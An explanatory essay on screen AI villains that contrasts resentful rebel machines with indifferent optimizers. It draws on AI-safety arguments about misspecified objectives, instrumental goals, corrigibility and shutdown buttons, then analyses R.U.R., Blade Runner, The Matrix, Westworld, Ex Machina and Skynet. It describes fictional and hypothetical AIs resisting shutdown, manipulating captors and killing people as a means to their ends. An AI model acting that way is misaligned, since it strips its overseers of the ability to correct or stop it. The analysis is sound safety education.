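# Why machines turn on people in film and television: resentment, awakening and the literal pursuit of goals

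## Two explanations of a dangerous machine

Robots, androids, ships' computers and military networks have been harming people in films and television series for decades, and two broad explanations for the harm recur. In some stories the machine is hostile to people, while in others it harms them without hostility, in pursuit of some other goal.

A *resentful rebel* is a machine in film or television that harms people because it hates them, holds a grievance, or wants revenge on them or freedom from them. An *indifferent optimizer* harms people without ill will, because they stand in the way of its goal, are useful for achieving it, or are exposed to the side effects of its actions. "Optimizer" comes from computer science, where it means a program that searches for whatever action scores best by some measure. A system's *objective* is the goal its makers give it or train it to pursue.

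Stories about rebel machines often include an *awakening*, the moment when a machine becomes conscious or self-aware and, as a result, stops obeying. Parra-Orlandoni (2026), in an opinion piece listed by the Harvard Kennedy School, argues that the popular myths about AI, from *I, Robot* to *The Terminator*, all center on the day the machine "wakes up". In this account, the machine acquires a will of its own, becomes sentient and decides that people are the problem. A story can include any one of these changes without the others.

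### Consciousness and hostility

A machine is conscious if it has experiences, and hostile if it aims to harm people. Films have portrayed machines that are conscious, hostile, both or neither.

| | Hostile | Not hostile |
|---|---|---|
| **Conscious** | *The Matrix* (1999): Agent Smith | *Her* (2013): Samantha |
| **No sign of consciousness** | *The Terminator* (1984): the robot assassin | *Fantasia* (1940): the enchanted broom |

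Agent Smith is a program that polices a simulated world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a decision theorist who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, singles him out in a book chapter on AI risk that circulated as a draft (Yudkowsky, 2006). Smith is cool and expressionless at first, but while interrogating a prisoner he shows his disgust with humanity through the same facial expression a human would make. Samantha, whom National Geographic lists among the emotional machines of science fiction, is an AI assistant who falls in love. She causes heartbreak but no physical injury.

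The assassin in *The Terminator* is the most arguable entry. It exists to kill one woman, so it is hostile by any useful test. The film shows the view through its cameras, but nothing in the plot requires it to feel anything about her or about itself, and it could be a guided missile with legs. (Skynet, the military network that sends it, is a separate character with motives of its own.)

Knowing that a machine has become conscious is therefore not enough to tell whether it is dangerous. An awakening plot also assumes that a conscious machine would resent its position as a person would. Yudkowsky traces that assumption to anthropomorphism. People predict other minds by imagining themselves in their place, which works well for other people but badly for anything else. He cites a 1996 experiment in which the psychologists Barrett and Keil told people stories about "Uncomp", a superintelligent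 computer whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the earth. Their subjects still pictured it in strongly human terms. However, the experiment concerned human limits, such as being in one place at a time, and did not test whether people would also expect Uncomp to bear a grudge. It is therefore better evidence for the general habit than for the specific expectation of resentment.

### Four questions for any screen machine

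Because consciousness is a poor guide to motive, it helps to ask about the motive directly.

1. **What does it finally want?** A machine may seize weapons or kill a guard as a step towards something else. Keep asking what each step is for until the answers run out. With a rebel they run out at people, whom it wants to punish or escape. With an optimizer they run out at a task, which may even be a kindly one, as with the doll in *M3GAN* and her orders to protect a child.
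2. **Does it hurt people as targets, obstacles, means or by-products?** Harm to a target is the point of the exercise. An obstacle is someone who might interfere. People are means when the machine uses their bodies or their labour, and by-products when its plan has no place for them at all.
3. **Would the harm stop if people freed it, apologised or got out of the way?** Only a machine with a grievance has any use for an apology. Getting out of the way saves people who were obstacles. Neither helps people whom the machine wants as raw material.
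4. **Did it change its mind, or only become more able at an old goal?** An awakening is a change of mind. The alternative is a machine that wants what it always wanted and now has the skill or the power to get it by worse methods.

A film can combine both explanations. In *The Matrix*, the machines use people as a means by farming their bodies for electricity, while Agent Smith loathes humans.

### The broom in *Fantasia*

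In "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a segment of Disney's *Fantasia* with no computer in it, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to carry water to a cauldron. The broom keeps carrying water after the cauldron is full, and the workshop floods. Mickey chops it up with an axe, but the splinters grow into new brooms, which carry more water.

Nate Soares worked through the scene in a talk at Google when he was executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe. MIRI published the transcript in April 2017 as *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. Yudkowsky had used the same example the year before in a talk at Stanford, which became MIRI's *AI Alignment*.

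Soares treats the spell as a program. Mickey sets the score at 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The broom estimates the expected score of each action open to it, then picks the best action it can find in the time it has, which need not be the best possible one. Because the score is either 1 or 0, the expected score is the probability that the cauldron is full.

Soares gives two reasons why this goal goes wrong, even though it seems modest, concerning only one cauldron and giving no extra points for extra buckets. First, Mickey's score omits nearly everything else he cares about. Soares writes in a few of the missing terms: −10 if the workshop floods, +0.2 if it's funny, −1,000,000 if someone gets killed. A *misspecified objective* is a stated goal that leaves out something the people who set it cared about, so that fulfilling it does damage. Second, the broom is maximising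 the probability that the cauldron is full, and a probability can almost always go a little higher. More water could raise it if the cauldron has a leak, or if "full" means slightly above the brim.

The table below illustrates the mechanism with invented probabilities. The values 1, 0 and −10 come from Soares. The table assumes that continued pouring is certain to flood the workshop.

| What the broom does | Chance the cauldron is full (invented) = the broom's score | Score once the flood counts |
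|---|---|---|
| Makes spare brooms, and they all keep pouring | 0.9999 | −9.0001 |
| Keeps pouring alone | 0.999 | −9.001 |
| Stops pouring but stays on watch for leaks | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Lets Mickey shut it down | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Mickey would prefer the broom to stop and keep watch, with shutdown a close second. The broom's own score ranks the spare brooms first and shutdown last. Continuing to pour scores 0.009 points higher than keeping watch, and the broom pursues even that gain because nothing in its score counts against it. The broom's score also doesn't include deaths, whereas Mickey's counts a death as −1,000,000, so that a one-in-a-million chance of drowning somebody cancels the whole value of a full cauldron.

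Staying on would be the better choice even if the broom had no way to flood anything. Keeping watch beats being off by 0.04, because a broom that is off cannot top up the cauldron if it leaks. Staying on is therefore an *instrumental goal*, something a system pursues because it helps with another goal. The same reasoning explains the spare brooms. Yudkowsky is explicit that they need no drive to survive or reproduce; each one slightly raises the chance of a full cauldron. Soares borrows a more everyday example from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. A robot on its way to buy milk will take the safer of two roads because it cannot fetch the milk if it is dead, even though it has no fear of death.

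One natural repair is to subtract points for effort. With the numbers above and a penalty of 0.01 points a bucket, the broom would stop pouring, because any amount of extra water would gain it less than 0.01 points. But it would still put up to four buckets' worth of effort into staying switched on. A broader repair would penalise every effect the broom has on the world, but that can go wrong too. In Yudkowsky's example, a machine told to cure cancer while changing as little as possible might make sure the patient still dies, to keep the death statistics unchanged.

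The broom also lacks *corrigibility*, a system's tendency to let people correct it, alter it or switch it off. Suppose Mickey adds a button that, when pressed, replaces the old score with a score of 1 for shutting down. If shutting down is certain to succeed and the expected score for filling the cauldron is at most 0.9999, the broom does better by provoking Mickey into pressing the button. If shutting down is riskier than filling the cauldron, the broom does better by keeping him away from the button.

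Mickey could adjust the shutdown score by exactly the gap, here −0.0001, so that the broom scores the same either way. According to both talks, this fails because the broom then acts as if the chance of anyone pressing the button were zero. It won't tamper with the button, but it will approve an update that deletes the button's wiring as dead code, or build a helper that ignores the button. Soares wanted a rule under which the operator can always switch the system over, the system has no incentive to influence that choice, and it has an incentive to keep the switch working. As of 2017, he said, his field had not found a rule that did all three.

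Russell had proposed a different approach in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, June 2016). His robot's purpose is to realise human values, but it starts out uncertain what those are and learns about them by watching what people choose. If someone reaches for the off switch, the robot can infer that it is about to do something people would not want, so it is better off letting them switch it off. This incentive comes entirely from the robot's uncertainty, so a robot that became wrongly certain about human values would lose it. Russell thought the safety problem as a whole "feasible but not easy".

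The broom never rebels or grows wiser in any of this. Soares argues that goals and capabilities are "orthogonal", meaning that you can't infer which goal a system has from how well it pursues it. Some people expect a clever enough machine to drop cauldron-filling as a goal beneath its intelligence, but it need not. A programmer could build a broom that gets bored, or could just as well build one whose search improves every year while the score stays at 1 and 0.

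The example simplifies things, because Mickey writes his score by hand, whereas developers train current AI systems, and training may not instil the goal it rewards. Soares compares this to natural selection, which rewarded only genetic fitness but produced creatures that love beauty, enjoy good food and use birth control. A trained system might likewise end up pursuing something that only coincided with the objective during training. *Misalignment* is the broader term for any difference between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users want, whether the objective was bad or the system didn't learn it properly.

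### The researchers' complaint

People who work on AI risk have said for years that films make the public worry about the wrong thing. The best-known statement of the alternative is Yudkowsky (2008), a chapter in the Oxford University Press volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that can rearrange matter as it pleases. It neither hates people nor loves them, he writes, but their bodies contain atoms that it could put to another use. The AI would use people as raw material, and it would have no grievance that an apology could settle.

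Russell attributes the danger to competence. In Scientific American, he called Hollywood's theory of spontaneously evil machine consciousness "just silly". He saw the real problem as a machine that becomes extremely good at achieving something other than what people want. Such a machine could be as deadly as Hollywood's. A robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee has reason to disable its off switch, and even to kill anyone who might interfere.

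Eden (2016) argued in *The Singularity Controversy*, a think-tank report for policy makers, that the risks of AI arise from indifference, not malevolence. He wrote that nearly all careful accounts of superintelligent AI reject the robot uprising, yet critics keep attacking film plots as though they were the scientific hypothesis. He blamed *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* for much of the confusion, but not *2001: A Space Odyssey* or *Ex Machina*, whose AIs he thought subtler and more rational. Soares made a similar distinction in *Scary AI Is More "Fantasia" Than "Terminator"*, published in Nautilus, where he called the broom in *Fantasia* a much better illustration than the Terminator.

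Both men have continued to make this point. In December 2025, Soares said on the podcast The Great Simplification that he expected AI built with anything like today's methods to kill everyone, though not because the AIs "would hate us per se". Air Mail reported after ChatGPT's release that Russell saw the biggest challenge as how people have been thinking about the machines, rather than what machines think of people.

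*Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book on AI risk, rejects the vengeful machine and, just as firmly, the machine that follows its instructions without ever realising that people wanted something else. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a sufficiently capable AI would know exactly what its operators meant, and they fear that it wouldn't care. The broom in *Fantasia* looks merely stupid, but one that understood Mickey perfectly would still rank its actions by the same score, 1 for a full cauldron and 0 for an empty one.

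AISafety.info, a site that explains AI risk to newcomers, reports that many researchers dislike the Terminator comparison because audiences take Skynet for malicious when it could simply be amoral. It also reports that other writers, including the journalist Matt Yglesias, have defended parts of the comparison. Yudkowsky conceded at Stanford that reasoning from a Disney cartoon is the fallacy of arguing from fictional evidence. The broom can illustrate an argument about scores and probabilities, but neither it nor a hateful robot on screen is evidence for or against that argument.

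The complaint makes one claim about cinema, that dangerous machines on screen mostly hate people or become conscious, and another about technology, that real ones would do harm through indifference. One claim could be wrong even if the other is right. The researchers were writing about AI, and as evidence about films they cited only a handful of famous titles. Testing both claims requires examining the films machine by machine, starting with the machines that do have a grievance, and then the behavior of AI systems in 2025 and 2026.

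## Machines with a grievance: Blade Runner, The Matrix, Westworld and Ex Machina

The resentful machine came to film from the theatre. In 1920 the Czech writer Karel Čapek published *R.U.R.*, a play in which artificial workers exterminate humanity. His brother Josef suggested calling them "robots", from *robota*, the forced labour that serfs owed their lords. Čapek's robots are made of artificial flesh and pass easily for people, so they are closer to the androids of *Blade Runner* than to mechanical robots.

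### Cheap labour and revolt in *R.U.R.*

In *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (Čapek, 1923), an early English version of the play, the factory's general manager, Domin, explains the product to a visitor, Helena Glory. He tells her that the best worker is the cheapest, so the designer left out everything that doesn't help with the job, such as feeling happy or playing the piano. A robot sells for $150 fully dressed and costs three-quarters of a cent an hour to run. Helena has come to liberate the robots and finds that they want nothing. When Domin tries to send his typist, Sulla, to the dissecting room to prove that she is a robot, Sulla doesn't object.

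Ten years later the robots kill everyone but one man. On their last afternoon, the managers argue about the cause. Dr. Gall, the head of physiology, confesses that he secretly altered a few hundred robots, chiefly their "irritability". Helena had begged him to give them souls, hoping that robots who were more human would not hate people. Domin replies that nobody can hate man more than man. Busman, who keeps the accounts, objects that Gall altered only one robot in a million, and blames the number that customers ordered. Alquist, the builder, blames everyone in the room, including himself, for putting profit and progress first. Governments had also bought robots as soldiers, and a newspaper reports that these robots have killed more than 700,000 civilians.

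Radius, one of Gall's altered robots, leads the revolt. He tells Helena that he doesn't want a master, then that he wants to be master over people. When Alquist, the only survivor, asks why the robots destroyed mankind, Radius tells him to read history and says that slaughter and domination are necessary for anyone who wants to be human.

David Wyllie's fuller translation of Čapek's *R.U.R.* makes the robots more pitiable. One robot reminds Alquist that people gave the robots weapons, and later tells him that they were machines until pain and horror changed them. Another adds that they now have a soul. Their leader Damon, half dissected in the search for the lost formula of life, staggers back on stage in a bloody sheet, crying that it is better to be alive. The 1923 version has none of this, so its audiences met robots who sounded more like conquerors than victims.

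Even in this first rebellion, the robots hate their masters but keep doing the work they were given, somewhat like the broom in *Fantasia*. Their manifesto orders them to kill all people, spare the factories and mines, and then go back to work. A year later, nine million spindles are running day and night, the robots have no room left for what they make, and nobody is alive to use it.

The 1935 Soviet film *Loss of Sensation* told a different story from Čapek's play but put its title, R.U.R., on the robots. In 1938 the BBC broadcast 35 minutes of the play, the first science fiction on television. It is harder to establish whether later film-makers took the plot from Čapek or from one another, but they kept its main parts: a company builds artificial people for work, the workers begin to feel, and the owners go on treating them as stock.

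### What Roy Batty wants

The opening text of Ridley Scott's *Blade Runner* (1982) describes replicants, artificial humans who do "slave labor" on other planets. Police on Earth shoot them on sight. In *BR Multi Script*, Netrunner's fan transcript of the film's main versions, an airship over Los Angeles plays an advertisement offering emigrants a replicant as a body servant or "a tireless field hand". A group of replicants has killed 23 people, seized a shuttle and come to Earth. Deckard, a policeman, has orders to kill those still at large.

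Their leader, Roy Batty, wants to live longer. The designers had copied human beings in everything but emotion. They thought replicants might develop their own emotions within a few years, including hate and envy, so they limited the lifespan to four years as a precaution. Batty's police file dates his creation to 8 January 2016, and the film takes place in November 2019, so he has about two months left.

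When Batty meets his maker, Eldon Tyrell, he proposes one biochemical repair after another, and Tyrell explains why each would fail or kill the patient. Tyrell assures him that the company made him as well as it could. "But not to last," Batty replies. He kisses Tyrell on the mouth, then crushes his skull. The killing doesn't extend Batty's life, so it makes sense only as revenge.

The film-makers' explanations are more down to earth than most criticism of the film. Karel Segers, who writes about screenplays, reports that the screenwriter Hampton Fancher based the four-year lifespan on the built-in obsolescence of cars and meant the kiss only as a "Good-bye, Pa". If that second-hand account is right, Batty's grievance is that of a product whose manufacturer designed it to wear out.

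In the rooftop scene at the end of *Blade Runner*, Batty watches Deckard hang from a girder, tells him that to be a slave is to live in fear, and then saves him. Scott explained the rescue in an interview with Foundas, *Ridley Scott Replays Blade Runner*, saying that Deckard's defiance impressed Batty, who would probably have stamped on his hand if he had begged. Scott also confirmed that the nail Batty drives through his own palm deliberately echoes Christ, though he didn't want to push the comparison too far. He therefore wanted the audience to see Batty, who has murdered several people, as a martyr.

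J. F. Sebastian's death is hard to reconcile with that account. Sebastian, a lonely genetic designer with a disease that ages him too fast, takes the replicants in and gets Batty in to see Tyrell. Batty and his companion Pris flatter him because they need him, and the police later find his body with Tyrell's. Batty has a just complaint against Tyrell, but his pursuit of it also leads to Sebastian's death.

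### *The Matrix* and the trial of a servant

In *The Matrix* (1999), Agent Smith's disgust at humanity breaks through his composure while he interrogates the rebel leader Morpheus. He compares human beings to a virus that multiplies until it has used up every resource. Then he sends the other agents out, takes off his earpiece and admits that he can't stand the simulated world, especially its smell. He guards that world but thinks of himself as a prisoner in it. He wants the access codes to Zion, the last human city, because once Zion falls he will have no more work to do in the simulation and can leave.

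The humans in the pods have done nothing to deserve this. They grew up inside the simulation, generations after the war that put their ancestors there, and even Morpheus doesn't know which side struck first. The Wachowskis, who wrote and directed the film, answered that question in *The Animatrix* (2003), a collection of animated shorts. Its two-part film "The Second Renaissance", directed by Mahiro Maeda, presents the war as a file in Zion's archives.

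The conflict begins when a household robot called B1-66ER kills its owner, who had decided to scrap it. The robot's name looks like a nod to Bigger Thomas, the Black defendant in Richard Wright's novel *Native Son*. At its trial it explains that it did not want to die. The court treats it as property, which an owner may destroy at will, and governments then order the destruction of its whole kind. Human sympathisers march alongside the machines, and police and mobs attack them. The surviving machines found their own country, Zero One, and make goods so well that human economies suffer. They apply to join the United Nations, which turns them away. The machines set out to conquer only after human forces bomb Zero One with nuclear weapons.

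This history changes the meaning of the 1999 film, in which the machines used human bodies and Smith loathed humans, but neither was shown to have been wronged. The short gives them a history of injury, modelled openly on slavery and the struggle for civil rights, and makes the decisive question a legal one about who can own whom. This explains why the machines went to war, but it does much less to explain Smith, who never mentions the trial and seems to hate people mainly for being near him.

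### Memory and suffering in *Westworld*

In Michael Crichton's film *Westworld* (1973), the robots in a theme park begin to malfunction, the fault spreads like an infection, and a robot gunslinger starts killing guests. The robots have no grievance against the people they attack. Jonathan Nolan and Lisa Joy kept the park for their 2016 HBO series but gave the robots a grievance.

In the television series Westworld, the robots, called hosts, repeat the same scripted days. Guests pay to do whatever they like to them, including rape and murder, and technicians then repair the hosts' bodies and wipe their memories. The business depends on the wiping, because hosts can't resent abuse they don't remember. Early in the first season the park's surviving founder, Robert Ford, adds the "reveries", small gestures that draw on memories the technicians failed to erase. Dolores, a rancher's daughter, starts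 to recall earlier versions of her life. Maeve, who runs the brothel, remembers an earlier role in which a guest killed her daughter.

In the season's last episode, Ford explains that his dead partner, Arnold, believed suffering led hosts to wake, and that by suffering he meant the pain of finding that the world is not as one wants it. Nolan and Joy show this happening in steps. The hosts remember what people did to them, suffer from remembering, and come to understand that the suffering is their own. Other films and shows usually put a machine's awakening down to enough computing power or a bolt of lightning, without much explanation. When Dolores turns a gun on the guests, her reasons go back decades. Čapek's robots also told Alquist that their souls came from suffering.

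In *Westworld*, Ford wants the hosts to revolt, a complication that *R.U.R.* lacks. He gives Dolores the means to kill him, and Maeve learns that somebody wrote her escape into her code, including boarding the train out. She then gets off the train to look for her daughter, which may be the first thing she does that nobody planned. Until then, the hosts could be either rebelling or following their last set of instructions.

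### *Ex Machina*: prisoner or planner

Alex Garland's *Ex Machina* (2014) is much harder to classify. Nathan, who owns a search engine company, invites a young programmer, Caleb, to his remote house to judge whether his robot Ava is conscious. Caleb grows close to Ava, who is kept behind glass, and learns that Nathan means to overwrite her mind for the next model. Caleb reprograms the locks, and Ava gets out. She kills Nathan with the help of Kyoko, another robot, covers herself in the skin of older models, and leaves in the helicopter that was coming for Caleb. Caleb is left trapped in the house, where he will presumably die.

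Most of the important scenes support two readings.

| Scene | Ava as a wronged prisoner | Ava as a planner |
|---|---|---|
| She asks Caleb what will happen to her if she fails the test | She is afraid of dying | She gives him a reason to rescue her |
| She causes power cuts so that they can talk unobserved | She has no other privacy | She chooses what Nathan can hear |
| She asks Nathan whether it is strange to have made something that hates him | She hates him | She is working on him too |
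| She kills Nathan | He lied about ever letting her out | He is standing in her way |
| She leaves Caleb locked in | He came as one of her examiners | He is no longer useful and knows what she is |
| She goes to watch people at a busy crossing | She had told Caleb she wanted to | She can pass for anyone there |

Two other scenes support different readings of Ava's escape. In one, Caleb finds recordings of Nathan's earlier robots, one of whom demands to be let out and beats at her prison until her arms break apart. The recordings show that Nathan is cruel, whatever Ava's motives are. In the other, Nathan tells Caleb that the test was never the one he described. He says Ava was a rat in a maze whose only way out was Caleb, and that she would need imagination, sexuality and empathy to use him. By this account, Nathan gave Ava the goal of escaping, and she achieved it.

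Garland has said in interviews that he sympathizes with Ava, but his screenplay also makes her seem alien. It includes a shot near the end, not in the finished film, that shows the helicopter pilot from her point of view, with the pilot's speech heard as pulses of noise. She could hear people this way and still have been a prisoner.

The two readings are compatible. The grievance explains why Ava wants to leave, and the planning explains how she treats anyone in her way. A human prisoner might charm a visitor, escape and abandon him, and nobody would doubt that the imprisonment was wrong. Batty and Pris used Sebastian in much the same way. The readings conflict only if the second is taken further, so that Ava feels nothing and escape is only the task Nathan set. In that case, her imprisonment wronged nobody. The film has some evidence against this. Ava smiles to herself as she leaves the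 house, when there is no one left to fool, and then goes where she had said she would go.

Ava is hardest to classify by the question about release, because Caleb freed her and came to harm anyway. AISafety.info lists *Ex Machina* with *2001: A Space Odyssey* among films whose AIs have apparently harmless aims that still set them against their creators. That description fits Caleb's fate well but leaves out Ava's good reason to hate Nathan.

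### Is the grievance a mistake about AI?

These stories are about servitude. An artificial servant lets a writer ask how far an owner will go with someone the law counts as a thing. Researchers who complain about rebel machines treat the plots as bad forecasts, but Čapek probably did not intend his play as a forecast. Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, an online guide to the play, quotes his reply to critics who dwelt on the robots: he was "much more interested in men than in Robots". The same defence applies to the other stories.

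These stories also treat the machine's psychology more carefully than the complaint suggests. Čapek's robots have no resentment until Gall makes them more human. Batty is a copy of a human being, and his makers expected him to start hating. The hosts have human faces, human memories and years of abuse. In each case the writer gives a reason why this particular machine would resent its position as a person would. It would be a mistake to apply the conclusion to machines in general, including those that nobody built to resemble a person. The Wachowskis come closest to that mistake with Smith, a policing program, because they give him human revulsion and never explain where he got it.

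*AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues, 2024) makes a serious argument that something like these plots could happen. It sorts possible futures by whether advanced AI is conscious and whether society believes that it is. If AI is conscious, people might make it suffer through forced labour, painful experiments or abuse for entertainment, which the paper illustrates with *Westworld*. The AI might then want to retaliate. The danger depends on what the systems are and how people treat them, and it exists even where people know that the systems are conscious and mistreat them anyway.

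The argument holds only if several things are true. Machines must be capable of consciousness, which some theorists deny because they think only living things can be conscious. Machines must also be able to suffer, and people must in fact mistreat them. The suffering must make them want to hit back, and they must have the power to do it. Fernandez and colleagues defend keeping an open mind about machine consciousness at some length, but they offer the wish to hit back only as a possibility. A mind of a different design might suffer without wanting revenge, though the films assume that machines would react as humans do. Fernandez and colleagues thought the AI systems of 2024 were probably not conscious. Their risk levels are their own judgements, which they call a rough guide.

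Those judgements don't support the moral that most of these stories suggest, that people would have been safe if they had recognised the machines as persons. Fernandez and colleagues rate the future in which society wrongly takes conscious AI to be unconscious as the worst overall, mainly because the AIs might suffer so much. But they put the risk of humans losing control higher in the futures where society believes that AI is conscious. Rights would give AI systems a claim on resources that people need, and a badly motivated system could exploit the trust that came with those rights, much as Ava exploits Caleb's. Their main recommendation is against deliberately building conscious machines.

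## Skynet in the Terminator films

Skynet, the American military network that starts a nuclear war, never appears or speaks in the first two *Terminator* films. Almost everything we learn about its motive comes from two short speeches, which give conflicting accounts of what triggered the attack.

### Two accounts of the war

In *The Terminator* (1984), Kyle Reese, a soldier from the future, explains the war to Sarah Connor while they hide from the police in a car. The military had trusted a new defense computer to run everything. It "got smart", saw all people as a threat, "not just the ones on the other side", and decided on extermination in a microsecond. Reese was born after the war and prefaces this account with "they say", so he is repeating what the survivors believe. He doesn't say that the computer was conscious or that anyone tried to switch it off.

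In *Terminator 2* (1991), a Terminator that the resistance has reprogrammed recounts Skynet's history. Skynet goes online on August 4, 1997, learns at a geometric rate, and becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on August 29. Its operators panic and try to pull the plug, and Skynet fights back by launching its missiles at Russia, starting a nuclear war that kills three billion people. When Sarah's son John asks why it attacked Russia, the Terminator answers that Skynet knew the Russian counterattack would destroy its enemies in America.

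Skynet's attack is much easier to excuse in the second account. The Terminator reports nothing hostile in the 25 days before the operators panic, and by then people are trying to end Skynet's existence. Killing three billion people still seems far out of proportion to a threat from one control room, but a machine that cares only about its survival has no reason to respond proportionately. It would treat every living person as a small risk of someone switching it off later, much as the broom in *Fantasia* kept pouring for a slightly better chance of a full cauldron. The film never explains why the operators couldn't finish switching Skynet off in the half hour or so that a missile takes to reach Russia.

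The computer was originally much closer to a resentful rebel. In *Terminator*, the treatment that preceded the screenplay (Cameron, 1982), it decides "to have done with the folly that was Man" and create real order on the planet for the first time. Humans are obsolete, and the treatment calls the machines' regime a "cybernetic Reich". Nine months later, the fourth draft of the script, *Terminator* (Cameron, 1983), replaced this contempt with Reese's line about a threat. It kept the death camps, where the machines burn a number into each prisoner's arm and keep some people alive to load bodies.

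The sequels by other directors changed the story again. In *Terminator 3* (2003), General Robert Brewster connects Skynet to the military's systems to destroy a virus that is crippling computer networks. The virus turns out to be Skynet. SF Encyclopedia fairly describes the film's AIs as Brewster's accidental creation. This Skynet attacks before anyone tries to switch it off.

| Version | What sets the computer off | What it wants |
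|---|---|---|
| 1982 treatment | Human folly | A world that machines run |
| *The Terminator* (1984) | It becomes intelligent and sees all people as a threat | To remove the threat |
| *Terminator 2* (1991) | Its operators try to switch it off | To survive |
| *Terminator 3* (2003) | Nothing that people do to it | Unexplained, though it treats humans as its enemy |

*Terminator Salvation* (2009) and *Terminator Genisys* (2015) gave Skynet a human face and voice. Cameron returned as a producer for *Terminator: Dark Fate* (2019). In Den of Geek's *How James Cameron Came Back for Terminator*, he says that David Ellison, who runs the production company Skydance, proposed a direct sequel to *Terminator 2*. In *Dark Fate*, Sarah has prevented Skynet's creation, but people later build Legion, an AI for cyberwarfare, and it turns on them.

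### Cameron's own explanations

Cameron has talked more about people and weapons than about Skynet's feelings. In The Ringer's 2021 oral history of *Terminator 2*, he said the film's liquid-metal assassin disguises itself as a policeman because the story "isn't about machines" but about people's tendency to become machines and lose their compassion.

According to the same interview, the machines in Cameron's first outline think hard before sending the liquid-metal robot into the past, because it is an experimental weapon that terrifies even them. Their fear suggests that Skynet's motive is closer to self-preservation than hatred.

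Cameron's warnings about real AI are also about weapons. In a 2017 interview with The Hollywood Reporter, carried on Skydance's website, he said that the science fiction of the 1980s was "now imminent". *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi* (Kellman and Bahr, 2026) quotes him as saying in 2023 that the weaponization of AI was the biggest danger, because it leaves no way to de-escalate, and as calling the Skynet problem "an actual thing" in 2024. In a 2025 Rolling Stone interview, reported in GamesRadar+'s *James Cameron thinks AI "superintelligence" is one of three "existential threats"*, he described a more specific danger, which doesn't require a machine that hates anyone. He argued that war now moves so fast that only a superintelligence could keep up with the decisions, and that a military might therefore give one control of its nuclear weapons.

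In BFI's *The Terminator came to me in a dream*, Cameron said that the image of a chrome skeleton came from a dream, and that at the time he also thought nuclear war was likely and that people who ignored the threat were delusional. His account only partly supports Kellman and Bahr, who doubt that he meant the original film as a warning at all because the idea reportedly came to him in a fever dream.

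### Is Skynet malicious?

Many people who write about AI risk use Skynet as the standard example of a machine that hates people. Eden called it a "malevolent artificial superintelligence". On the podcast *The Weeds* in 2021, the journalist Kelsey Piper complained of science fiction in which robots "develop a deep loathing for humanity" and come with guns. In 2018 the podcaster Sam Harris called spontaneously malicious robots a cartoon fear that no serious person holds. His guest, Yudkowsky, said everyone in the debate was tired of journalists putting a picture of the Terminator on every article.

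The pseudonymous writer skluug collected these last remarks in a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum and pointed out that the films contain no such hatred. In both speeches, Skynet acts because people threaten it. Skluug suspected that the critics were thinking of *The Matrix*, where Agent Smith calls humanity a plague. Yglesias took up the argument in *The case for Terminator analogies*, published in his newsletter, Slow Boring. He admitted that the androids with shotguns are a distraction and said the useful part happens offscreen, when Skynet launches the missiles.

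The dialogue supports skluug's point about hatred, because neither speech mentions loathing, revenge or any grievance. Kellman and Bahr, writing for the Associated Press, also give Skynet's motive as self-preservation.

Skluug also calls the plot a case of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different final goals will tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. The dialogue shows that extermination is a means, because Skynet kills people to remove a threat. But survival is an instrumental goal only if it serves some further goal, and neither speech names one, so Skynet may simply want to exist. Yglesias writes that Skynet "can't achieve its goals if it's dead", but he can't point to a goal.

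Some commentators attribute Skynet's attack to an order from its makers. According to TNW's *A beginner's guide to the AI apocalypse* (2019), they programmed Skynet to safeguard the world, and it concluded that humans were the biggest threat to the world. This would make Skynet a textbook case of a misspecified objective, but neither Reese nor the Terminator mentions such an order in his speech. Reese calls the system a defense network, and the Terminator refers to Skynet's own enemies, not the world's.

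Yglesias has a more modest version, in which the military gave Skynet "some kind of instruction to eliminate threats". That is a reasonable guess given Reese's phrase about the other side, since a defense computer presumably had orders about enemies and then widened the category of enemy. An article in The Conversation raises the possibility that Skynet reacted as its designers set it up to, by defending against all attacks, including one on itself. This is the best of the three explanations. However, any explanation based on an order to defend the United States has the same problem in *Terminator 2*, where Skynet fires at Russia to bring a nuclear strike down on the United States. That makes sense only if Skynet was defending itself and not the country.

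AISafety.info lists two more points that defenders of the comparison make, about the failed shutdown and the arms race. The shutdown is in *Terminator 2*, although not in Reese's account. It is the most useful part of either film for explaining AI risk, because the operators decide they have a problem only after they have given the system control of the missiles.

The arms race is harder to find in the first two films. Reese mentions another side, but when the Terminator describes the attack on Russia, John objects that the Russians are friends now. The Terminator describes something closer to ordinary procurement. Cyberdyne becomes the military's largest computer supplier, its unmanned bombers fly with a perfect record, the Skynet funding bill passes, and humans are then removed from strategic decisions. Each step seems justified by the success of the previous one. Yglesias gets his arms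 race mostly from *Terminator 3*, where blowing up Cyberdyne has only delayed Skynet, and from his own view that no military will stop this research while its rivals continue. That view may well be right about real militaries, but the first two films do little to support it.

Skluug concedes that the comparison has one weakness, because Skynet is supposed to be a new order of intelligence but fights a war that people can win and never does anything especially clever. Skluug argues that a real superintelligence would be "worse than Terminator", so this weakness is no reason to worry less.

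### Why Skynet seems to hate people

Many careful people remember Skynet as a hateful machine, even though the dialogue is so free of hatred. That impression comes largely from the films themselves.

The part of the *Terminator 2* speech that people remember is Skynet's awakening, which happens at an exact time of day and is followed almost at once by three billion deaths. The speech mentions the operators' panic in a few words between the two. Without those words, the story is about a machine that wakes up and decides to kill everyone. With them, Skynet's awakening frightens its operators, and it disobeys only when they try to switch it off.

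Audiences don't see Skynet in the first two films, so they judge it by the machines it builds, which are metal skeletons with red eyes and full sets of teeth. Cameron sketched the first one on hotel stationery after his fever dream, and a second drawing shows it menacing a woman as she crawls away. He told the BFI that the character owes as much to the killers of 1970s slasher films as to science fiction, and he named Michael Myers, the murderer in *Halloween*, alongside Roy Batty and the gunslinger from *Westworld*. The skull exposed when the skin burns off is there to frighten the audience, since an infiltration machine only needs to look human on the outside.

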